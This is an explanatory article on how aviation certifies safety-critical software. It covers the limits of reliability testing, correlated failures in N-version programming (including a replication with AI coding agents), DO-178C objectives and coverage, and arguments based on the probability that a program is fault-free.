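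Engineers had considered engine fragments before the FAA approved the DC-10. In January 1970 the agency imposed a special condition requiring design features to minimise hazardous damage from a broken engine rotor. Douglas replied that July that it had isolated the engines and their associated systems from one another, so the chance that the failure of one would affect the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this reply 16 days later, but did not attach a number to the term "extremely remote" until 1982. It did not publish specific guidance on the size, energy and spread of fragments until 1988, and the damage to the DC-10 did not fully match even that guidance.

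Single events had already disabled several hydraulic systems at once on other wide-body airliners. In 1971 a Boeing 747 struck a lighting structure on takeoff and lost three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1981 fragments from the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 disabled three of its four. In 1985 a faulty repair to a pressure bulkhead gave way on a 747 in Japan, disabling all four systems and causing a crash that killed more than 500 people.

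The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the 1989 crash was United's failure to detect a fatigue crack in the fan disk, because its inspections took too little account of human limitations. The crack was about half an inch long at the last inspection, 760 flights before the crash. The NTSB also found that Douglas should have protected the hydraulics better, and that the certification requirements should have given more weight to random engine debris. It saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind, and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power.

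The FAA ordered airlines to fit a valve that closes automatically when one of the DC-10's systems loses fluid. The valve seals off the pipes in the tail and preserves enough fluid for limited control. Under the FAA's 2024 rule, a broken engine rotor is still exempt from both the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on catastrophic single failures. The applicant must instead take design precautions to minimise the danger.

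## Why can testing not show that software meets the target?

A fault tree needs a probability for every cause in it, including an error in the program that both elevator computers run. A new program has no service record, so engineers would have to measure its failure rate in tests. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion flight hours would take far more testing than is practical.

### Whether software has a failure rate

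Some engineers reject such a rate because software does not wear out. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software's reliability can only be given as 1 or 0.

The usual answer is to distinguish a fault in the program from the failures it causes. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a program that has failed on a particular input will always fail on it until someone removes the fault. The uncertainty is about when such an input will next arrive. The overlooked combination of speed and flap setting from the first section is one such input. If aircraft meet it once in 10 million flight hours on average, the program will send a wrong elevator command about that often, even though the program itself is not random.

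This rate depends on how the program is used. An airline that never flew with that flap setting at that speed would see no failures. Any measured rate therefore holds only for one operating distribution, which is the mix of situations and inputs that a system meets in normal use and how often each occurs.

### How long a test would take

The best-known calculation comes from two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assume that each input has the same small probability *p* of making the program fail. The probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is then:

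1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the program receives *K* inputs an hour for *t* hours, *n* equals *Kt*. When *p* is very small, the probability of at least one failure is almost exactly 1 − e^(−*Kpt*). Engineers use the same formula for parts that fail at a steady rate, and here that rate is *Kp* failures per hour.

Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. A flight control program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs on such a flight, so it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. A program exactly at this target would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once:

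| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 1 billion hours, or 114,000 years |
| 100 | 100 million hours, or 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours, or 114 years |

Butler and Finelli considered even ten copies a lot, because a complete fault-tolerant flight computer is expensive.

One failure is also weak evidence. A test that stops at the first failure and has a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good program would pass a program ten times worse than the target more than half the time. To cut that chance to about 1 percent, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. The target in these examples is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour. At the FAA's limit, the same test would take about 34 years, still longer than most manufacturers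 could wait to sell an aircraft.

### What a test without failures can show

Testers of safety-critical software usually hope to see no failures. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example of a protection system, which acts only on demand. If it handles 4,602 demands without a failure, testers can be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have only about a 1 percent chance of handling that many without a failure, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰² is about 0.01.

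For 99 percent confidence that software meets its target, the number of demands or hours tested without a failure must be about 4.6 divided by the target failure probability. For 95 percent confidence, it must be about 3 divided by that probability. At 99 percent confidence, a target of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, more than twice the total that the jets in Boeing's statistics have flown since 1959.

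The method works for modest targets. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has a software-based protection system that was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant, which also has a simpler hardware backup, found that one in 1,000 would be enough. The regulators accepted that figure based on evidence about the development process and analysis of the code. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported the figure with high confidence.

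Even at modest levels, the arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that testers draw their cases from the operating distribution, so each situation is as likely in the test as in use. Engineers often concentrate instead on extreme values, where programmers make many of their mistakes. This is a good way to find faults, but they cannot convert the results into a failure rate unless they know how often the extreme values occur in service.

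The second assumption is that testers can always tell whether an output is correct, using what software engineers call an oracle. If they take the expected elevator commands from requirements that don't account for the dangerous combination of speed and flap setting, the program will pass however often they test that combination.

Littlewood also concludes that after a programmer repairs a fault found in testing, the cautious course is to treat the result as a new program and start counting again from zero, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

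### Predicting the next period from the last

Littlewood cites a result from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) that a system that has run for a given number of hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving the same number again.

The argument is Bayesian, meaning it starts with the tester's belief before the test and updates it with the results. If the tester had no reason to favour one failure rate over another, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. A system must therefore have run for 990 hours without failure to have a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten.

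At the FAA's limit, the example fleet has a 91 percent chance of avoiding a given catastrophic condition throughout its 90 million hours. To predict the same chance for a program from testing alone, engineers would need to run it for about 910 million hours without a failure, ten times the fleet's lifetime total. They would need fewer hours if they already had good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

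Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if good design practice produced a program this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

### The dispute over constant probability

Daniels and Tudor dispute the assumption that a program is equally likely to fail each time it runs. Suppose a program mishandles 29 February. If testers start it on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. A program that counts its own runs could work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter overflows. Running a million copies for an hour each also doesn't reveal what happens in the second hour.

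Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples break the conditions for using the Bernoulli model, which treats executions as independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. The leap-year case supports this reply, since a test with no leap day does not sample dates as they occur in service. But it also shows how easily testers could break the conditions without noticing. To avoid this, they would have to know that the date mattered, and a program may depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody has listed.

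The dispute barely changes the conclusion for airliners. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability changes over time, testers have to measure it separately for each part of a flight, which takes even longer. Daniels and Tudor themselves think that the statistical models make people too confident in testing and, in general, cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### When faster testing helps

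Testers do not always have to run a program at the speed of its real use. What matters is how many inputs it receives in service and how long each takes to test. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected time to the first failure for a single copy with the same ten-hour target, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
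| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testing can therefore support very strict targets for a system that makes a quick decision once a day or once a month. This doesn't help with flight controls, which typically need at least ten inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to do more computing per input, and checking the answer can take longer than producing it.

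Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, which weakens the argument that testing would take too long. If engineers ran 10,000 simulated copies, each 1,000 times faster than real time, they could cover 10 billion hours in about six weeks. The difficulty would then be making the simulator realistic enough. Suppose it left out a situation that aircraft meet once in 100 million hours, and in which the program always fails. The test would miss these failures, yet the real failure rate would be ten times the FAA's limit. The example fleet would meet this situation about once in its lifetime, so engineers could hardly have learned its frequency from experience in advance.

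### Extrapolating from the faults already found

Most programs fail during testing, and programmers fix the faults as they find them. Engineers can use a reliability growth model to estimate the latest version's reliability from the lengthening intervals between failures. If the trend holds, they might predict a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of repair to less than 0.0008 at the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target of about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. But the model can't make its prediction until they have found all 23, and the last would appear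 only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. Finding the last bug would take between 150,000 and 680,000 years for four of the other programs, and 45,000 years for the fifth.

Software faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent causes first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood gives for a command and control system, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

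Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems by Adams, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation, or about 23 times in a billion hours. If one such fault in an airliner could cause a catastrophe, that fault alone would put the risk at more than twenty times the limit.

Growth models have another weakness, which Littlewood considers more serious for safety-critical systems. They extrapolate a trend across many repairs, so they provide almost no information about the latest one. If that repair made the program much worse, the earlier failure data would not show it. The only remedy is a long run without failures after the last change, which takes as long as the tests that the model was supposed to avoid.

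### Several versions of one program

Engineers can build a very reliable system from ordinary hardware by using redundancy, and some have tried to do the same with software. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. A variant with two programs controls the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings, of the Airbus A310. If the two programs disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can land without it.

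Voting among programs is attractive because it would make failure much rarer if the programs failed independently. Suppose each of three programs runs once a second and fails once in a million runs (*p* = 10⁻⁶), a rate testers can measure. A single program would fail about 3.6 times in 1,000 hours. If failures were independent, the probability that two or more programs failed together would be about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, so a system that took the majority vote would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli give this calculation to show how much the result depends on independence. Without independence, the system's probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

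Physical separation protects hardware channels, but it does not help with separate programs, because their errors come from human reasoning and different people can make the same mistake.

Testing cannot show whether the programs fail independently. The system fails whenever two programs fail together, so the probability of each joint failure must be below the target, and measuring that probability takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but they do so once in 10 million. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent and the system hundreds of times safer than it was.

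Programs can fail together even if their authors share no training or habits, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood calls this variation in the "intrinsic hardness" of the problem. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. Instead they do so once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

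### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence directly. They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to evaluate 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, from simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it.

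The result was 27 programs, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. The researchers ran each program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs for each case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a case if any output was wrong.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate across all 27 was seven cases in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

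Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, several students computed the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including on all 37 cases where another failed. The early analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain the pattern.

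### Criticism and replication

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers were classroom students who worked casually, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

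Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs had much lower failure rates than the critics' programs, at least where the critics had published theirs. The critics had also used students in their experiments. The Los Angeles group's latest study had a longer specification, but it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. That study counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. The group had published no test of whether failures were independent. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which the critic John Kelly took part, did test this and also rejected independence.

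The reply is convincing about independence in these experiments. It doesn't show how professional teams would do on a large system, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. They speculated that students might make more varied mistakes than professionals. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose faults caused failures on the same inputs as the faults in the program of a student with no professional experience.

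Extra versions did make the software considerably more reliable. Groups of three programs with majority voting failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one case in a million, so a prediction based on independence would have understated their failure rate about fortyfold.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment, replacing the students with AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. It gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Across a million cases, two or more of these failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.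 Even programs in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Many had the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting helped here too, cutting average failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed the rare, very bad results, but it could not correct a mistake that most of a group shared.

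## What does aviation ask of software in place of a failure rate?

Regulators ask for process evidence, the records of how developers specified, built and checked the program. DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA issued in December 2011, details what they expect. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives, describes activities that would meet them and lists the records that would show they were met. Developers may choose other activities if the regulator agrees.

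The American aviation regulations do not mention software, as Rushby notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way of showing compliance through an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A manufacturer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies to its software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) gives matching guidance and accepts alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

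The FAA still listed its circular as active in early 2026. The standards bodies have been drafting a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, and EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* gives June 2026 as the target date. A status report by the FAA (2025) mentions that the circular may be revised to go with the supplement.

### From severity to software level

The functional hazard assessment determines how much work DO-178C requires. Safety engineers consider the worst effect that the software's misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, and the severity of that effect sets the software level:

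| Worst effect | Software level | Objectives | Required coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Decision coverage |
| Major | C | 62 | Statement coverage |
| Minor | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | None |

Published counts of Level C objectives differ slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Holloway) gives 63, but *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes seven objectives that Level B adds to Level C, which leaves 62 of Level B's 69.

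An error in the elevator program from the earlier sections could make the pilots lose control of pitch, so that program belongs at Level A. A separate program that only alerts the crew when a channel has stopped might belong at Level C.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any software level. A developer who has met all 71 objectives still cannot enter "one in a billion per hour" for the program in a fault tree. For equipment failures, the maximum allowed probability falls by a factor of a hundred from major to hazardous, and again from hazardous to catastrophic. For software, the first step adds seven objectives and the second adds two. DO-178C does not claim that these additions make dangerous errors a hundred times rarer.

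The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives, because Level D requires very few checks on the detailed design or the source code. The higher levels also make some objectives stricter without adding new ones, for example by requiring someone other than the author to do the checking.

### One requirement from system to code

Suppose that engineers find that large elevator movements at high speed could overload the tail, and decide that the software should prevent them. At Level A, the requirement passes through five stages:

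1. The system requirement says what the aircraft needs: in flight above 250 knots, the elevators must not move more than 10 degrees up or down.
2. The high-level requirement says what the program must do. If the aircraft is airborne and either of two airspeed sensors reads above 250 knots, the program must limit every elevator command to 10 degrees.
3. The low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. It names the inputs, the order of the calculation and the value to output when a command exceeds the limit.
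4. The programmer writes the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs.
5. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, not from the code. They try speeds just below and just above 250 knots, and also abnormal inputs such as a missing sensor reading. Some tests must run on the same kind of computer as the aircraft will carry.

Reviewers check the result of each stage against the one before. They ask whether the high-level requirement complies with the system requirement, whether it is accurate and consistent with the others, and whether anyone could verify it. "Move the elevators smoothly" would fail the last check because no test could show whether the software meets it.

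Reviewers also examine the algorithm, especially where its output jumps. If the elevators are at 15 degrees when the aircraft passes 250 knots, this program will suddenly pull them back to 10, and the reviewers should ask whether that is safe.

Developers record trace links between the stages. An engineer should be able to follow these links from a system requirement down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If the links stop early, the program may lack something it needs. The engineer should also be able to trace each line of code back up to a requirement. If there is none, the code may do something that nobody asked for. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's learned parameters to requirements in this way, which is one reason DO-178C fits machine-learned components badly.

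Some requirements, called derived requirements, do not come from any requirement at the level above. For example, the software designers may decide that if a sensor stops sending data, the program should use its last reading for two seconds. DO-178C requires the developers to send derived requirements to the engineers responsible for system safety. Those engineers may know that the aircraft can gain a dangerous amount of speed in two seconds, which the software designers had no reason to consider.

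### Independence, configuration control and tools

DO-178C requires some checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than an item's author must verify it. According to Holloway and Graydon's lists, Level B requires this for twelve objectives that Level C lets authors check themselves. These include checking that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. The reviewer may work for the same company, and even on the same project. This independence helps against oversights, but less against shared mistakes like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

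Configuration control ensures that this evidence applies to the program that flies. Its objectives apply from Level D upwards. Every version of every item needs a unique label, and developers must record problems, control changes and be able to retrieve old versions. They must also control the tools they build with, because two versions of a compiler may produce slightly different executable code from the same source. They also need safeguards against loading unauthorised software into an aircraft.

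These records matter most when the program changes. The FAA circular requires a developer who modifies previously approved software to analyse what the change affects and decide which checks to repeat. If the speed in the example changes from 250 to 240 knots, the developer can follow the trace links to the requirements, code and tests involved.

Developers can therefore keep much of their evidence after a change, whereas they would have to restart a statistical test. This advantage depends on a correct impact analysis, since a change may affect parts of the program that nobody linked to it.

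Developers use software tools for much of this work, and an error in a tool could introduce or conceal an error in the aircraft. They must qualify a tool if they rely on it to replace, reduce or automate a required step without checking its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets objectives for five qualification levels. The level depends on the software level and on how the tool could do harm:

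- A tool that writes part of the airborne program could insert an error. For Level A software it needs the strictest qualification level, 1.
- A tool that automates one check may also justify leaving out a different check or development step. For Level A software it needs level 4.
- A tool that could only fail to detect an error, such as one that compares test results with expected values, needs level 5 whatever the software level.

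The aim, as Holloway and Graydon explain, is for the tool to give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

### Structural coverage

Testers write their tests from the requirements. After running the tests, developers measure which parts of the code they exercised. This structural coverage analysis shows whether the tests were thorough enough. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that it is not a form of testing. If part of the code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Code that no requirement calls for could be dangerous, and tests based on requirements may never reach it.

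The required test coverage rises with the software level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

The elevator limit depends on a decision of the form "(A or B) and C". A means that the first sensor reads above 250 knots, B means that the second one does, and C means that the aircraft is airborne. Three conditions that can each be true or false make eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

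| Test | A: first sensor above 250 | B: second sensor above 250 | C: airborne | Does the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. In the same way, tests 2 and 3 show that B matters, and tests 1 and 4 show that C does. Test 1 alone would execute the statement that applies the limit. Tests 1 and 3 would satisfy the rule for Level B by making the decision come out both ways, but they would not show that condition B or C has any effect.

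A decision with *n* separate conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values, but *n* + 1 tests are often enough to achieve MC/DC. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Holloway traces MC/DC to a compromise. The committee that wrote the previous edition, DO-178B, wanted developers of Level A software to test all of its logic but recognised that trying every combination was impractical. It adapted a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software. The official rationale for the lower levels is less detailed. For Level C, it records only that the committee deemed statement coverage satisfactory.

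Full coverage does not show that the program is correct. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B". All four tests would still give the expected answers, and coverage would still be complete. Yet the limit would not apply when both sensors read above 250 knots, as they normally should at high speed. A competent tester would try that case because the requirement covers it, but MC/DC does not require it.

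Tests can also miss a wrong number. If the programmer typed 350 instead of 250, tests at 200 and 400 knots would produce the same pattern of true and false. Testers would find this mistake only by trying speeds between 250 and 350 knots.

Coverage analysis also doesn't detect conditions that are missing altogether. If the safe limit also depends on the flap setting but nobody wrote that down, the code contains no flap condition to test, and the analysis would still show 100 percent coverage.

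### Proof in place of some tests

The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers use mathematical analysis as evidence for objectives that they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. They must state the requirement in a notation with an exact meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it does not.

For the elevator program, they might prove that whenever the aircraft is airborne and either sensor reads above 250 knots, the command stays within 10 degrees. This is a worst-case guarantee, a proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set, however unlikely. It would rule out both the "exactly one" mistake and the wrong number without anyone having to think of the right test.

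Developers must still test the program on the type of computer the aircraft uses, because the proof concerns a mathematical model of the program. Where proof replaces tests, test coverage can't reveal gaps, so developers must also show in other ways that they have analysed every requirement and that the code does nothing unintended.

Under the FAA circular, developers cannot use the DO-333 supplement on its own. Their certification plan has to explain which objectives apply to which parts of the software, and how the developers will meet those objectives. Holloway and Graydon compared the arguments for one group of Level D objectives with and without DO-333. The claims about the requirements were the same, and the supplement only added reasons for believing them. A proof is therefore stronger evidence that the program meets its requirements, but it can't show that the requirements are the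 right ones.

### The argument that DO-178C leaves implicit

DO-178C gives few reasons for its many objectives. With FAA support, Holloway and Graydon, researchers at NASA, tried to recover the reasoning by rewriting the standard as an assurance case. An assurance case generalises the safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some desired property. To avoid inventing reasons, they kept as close as they could to the standard's own words.

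The main argument for Level D is short:

1. The system requirements given to the software are valid and include everything it must do for safety.
2. The high-level requirements correctly express those system requirements.
3. The executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.
4. The software therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

The first step is an assumption, and DO-178C's objectives supply evidence for the second and third. A separate "confidence argument" gives reasons to trust that evidence. It covers planning, configuration control, quality assurance, dealings with the certification authority, and checks that the testing was adequate. For software at Level C and above, it also includes the low-level requirements and the source code.

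Much of the standard is about justifying confidence that the software is correct. In an early sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, Holloway placed 21 in the main argument and 36 in the confidence argument, and treated 14 as context. Statement coverage, for example, belongs in the confidence argument because a program can be correct even if its tests missed some statements, but there is less reason to believe that it is.

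The reconstruction also showed that, for many groups of objectives, neither DO-178C nor its volume of supporting information explains why meeting them is enough. In those cases, Holloway and Graydon could write only that it is. They report that committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this may be why manufacturers find that some assessors demand more than others.

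Holloway's main reason for making the argument explicit is that people who don't know why a method has worked cannot easily predict whether it will keep working. An explicit argument would also help a committee revise the standard without removing something important, and would allow comparisons with other approaches.

Rushby adds that a developer who wants to use an alternative method must give a rationale showing that it meets the safety objectives. This is difficult when the standard doesn't explain how its own methods meet them. DO-178C now suggests an assurance case as one way to present the rationale.

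Rushby supports assurance cases, which make the argument for safety explicit, but worries about ones written from scratch for a single product. Perhaps only the developers and the regulator will ever read them, and both may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A whole industry has scrutinized standards such as DO-178C, so he recommends building new cases from templates that have had similar scrutiny.

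Holloway and Graydon also found that nobody can fully judge the strength of the argument in the abstract, because it depends on what a particular project's requirements, reviews and test results contain. They think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

### Where safe requirements come from

The assumption in the first step reflects the main limit of DO-178C, which checks software against its requirements but leaves the safety of those requirements to others. Suppose the safe elevator limit depends on the flap setting as well as on speed. If the system requirement includes the flap setting but the high-level requirement omits it, a reviewer comparing the two should notice. If both omit it, the program can be dangerous even though the reviewers find agreement, the trace links are complete, the tests pass with full coverage and the proof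 holds. Holloway and Graydon warn that following the standard may then produce a correct implementation of bad requirements.

A separate set of guidelines, ARP4754 from the engineering society SAE, covers how to get the system requirements right. The current edition is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B. The FAA recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, in an advisory circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which was still active in early 2026.

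ARP4754 covers both validation, which means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification, which means checking that the design meets them. Engineers validate requirements through analysis, simulation, tests, reviews and experience with similar aircraft. Validation is harder to check than the later stages. A reviewer can compare code with a low-level requirement, but no higher document lists everything an aircraft needs to be safe, so engineers have to judge whether they have thought of every relevant situation.

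Dividing the work among groups adds to the difficulty. EUROCAE's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) notes that separate groups or companies often develop parts of an aircraft's systems, which depend significantly on one another. Each group may meet its own requirements but misunderstand what another group's system will do. ARP4754B therefore emphasises testing for unintended behaviour as engineers put the systems together. According to SAE's *AIR6218A Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026), developers still need guidelines for planning this work for the whole aircraft and across system boundaries.

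The software level also comes from the system-level process. If safety engineers misclassify a catastrophic failure condition as minor, the developers will comply with DO-178C by meeting 26 objectives instead of 71. They will not have to measure structural coverage and will be more likely to miss a critical error. The standard has no check that would reveal the wrong level.

The service record up to 2015 fits this division of responsibility. Rushby wrote that year that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements for systems that used software, but none to software that failed to meet its requirements.

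Holloway and Graydon question whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely connected to the rest of the aircraft. They also caution against using DO-178C alone in industries where software developers write their own requirements, because nobody else would have established that those requirements are safe.

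## Why should evidence about process make anyone expect software not to fail?

Developers who follow DO-178C spend most of their effort examining documents, code and tests, but the safety rule concerns what happens over millions of flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose a link between the two in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They observe that checks on finished critical software rarely find faults. If reviewers did find faults, they would doubt the whole development process. The paper concludes that the checks are valuable because they give confidence that the program has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults will not fail dangerously however long it flies, so nobody needs to measure its rate of dangerous failures.

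### The probability that a program has no faults

Littlewood introduced the idea in 2000, and its supporters often call such software "possibly perfect". *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes perfection from correctness. A program is correct if it meets its requirements, but perfect only if the requirements are also right. The elevator program whose requirements left out the flap setting could be correct but not perfect. In the theory, "fault-free" software must also be free of faults in its requirements, but only faults that could cause failures of the severity in question count. A program that misspells a message to the crew might still be free of catastrophic faults.

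Any particular program either has such a fault or does not, but *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to understand the probability that it has none. The probability can be the strength of an assessor's belief, or it can be the fraction of fault-free programs among all those that developers might have written for the same problem using the same process. To learn about this fraction, testers would have to follow many programs from the same process, rather than run one program many times as they do to learn about a failure rate.

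Zhao and colleagues also think that people may find perfection easier to believe than an extremely low failure rate. Someone who claims a rate of one in a billion seems to admit that the program has faults, while insisting that they almost never cause a failure. A claim of perfection can be based on a design simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

### The survival formula

Let *p* be the probability that a program is fault-free, and let *q* be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The chance of surviving *n* flights has two parts:

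1. With probability *p*, the program is fault-free and survives every flight.
2. With probability 1 − *p*, it is faulty. It then survives one flight with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent flights with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Adding the two gives:

P(survive *n* flights) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*, so the probability of survival never falls below *p*.

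Suppose that *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 1 in 10,000. On average, such a program has a one in a million chance of failing on its first flight (0.01 × 1/10,000). The table compares it with a program that certainly has a fault and fails on one flight in a million:

| Flights | Survival if 99 percent likely to be fault-free | Survival if certainly faulty, failing once in a million flights |
|---|---|---|
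| 1,000 | 99.905% | 99.900% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 99.0% | Practically zero |

Over 1,000 flights, the two programs are almost indistinguishable, because even a faulty version of the first has a 90 percent chance of completing them without failing. Over a million flights, the first program would almost certainly fail if it were faulty, but there is a 99 percent chance that it isn't.

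Rushby and colleagues use 0.99 as a stand-in for whatever "not expected to occur" means. That is higher than the 91 percent chance that the example fleet from the earlier sections had of avoiding a given catastrophic condition at the one-in-a-billion limit. But the 0.99 has to cover all the critical software on the aircraft. If ten programs were each 99 percent likely to be fault-free and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all ten were fault-free would be about 90 percent, and for a hundred programs it would be 37 percent.

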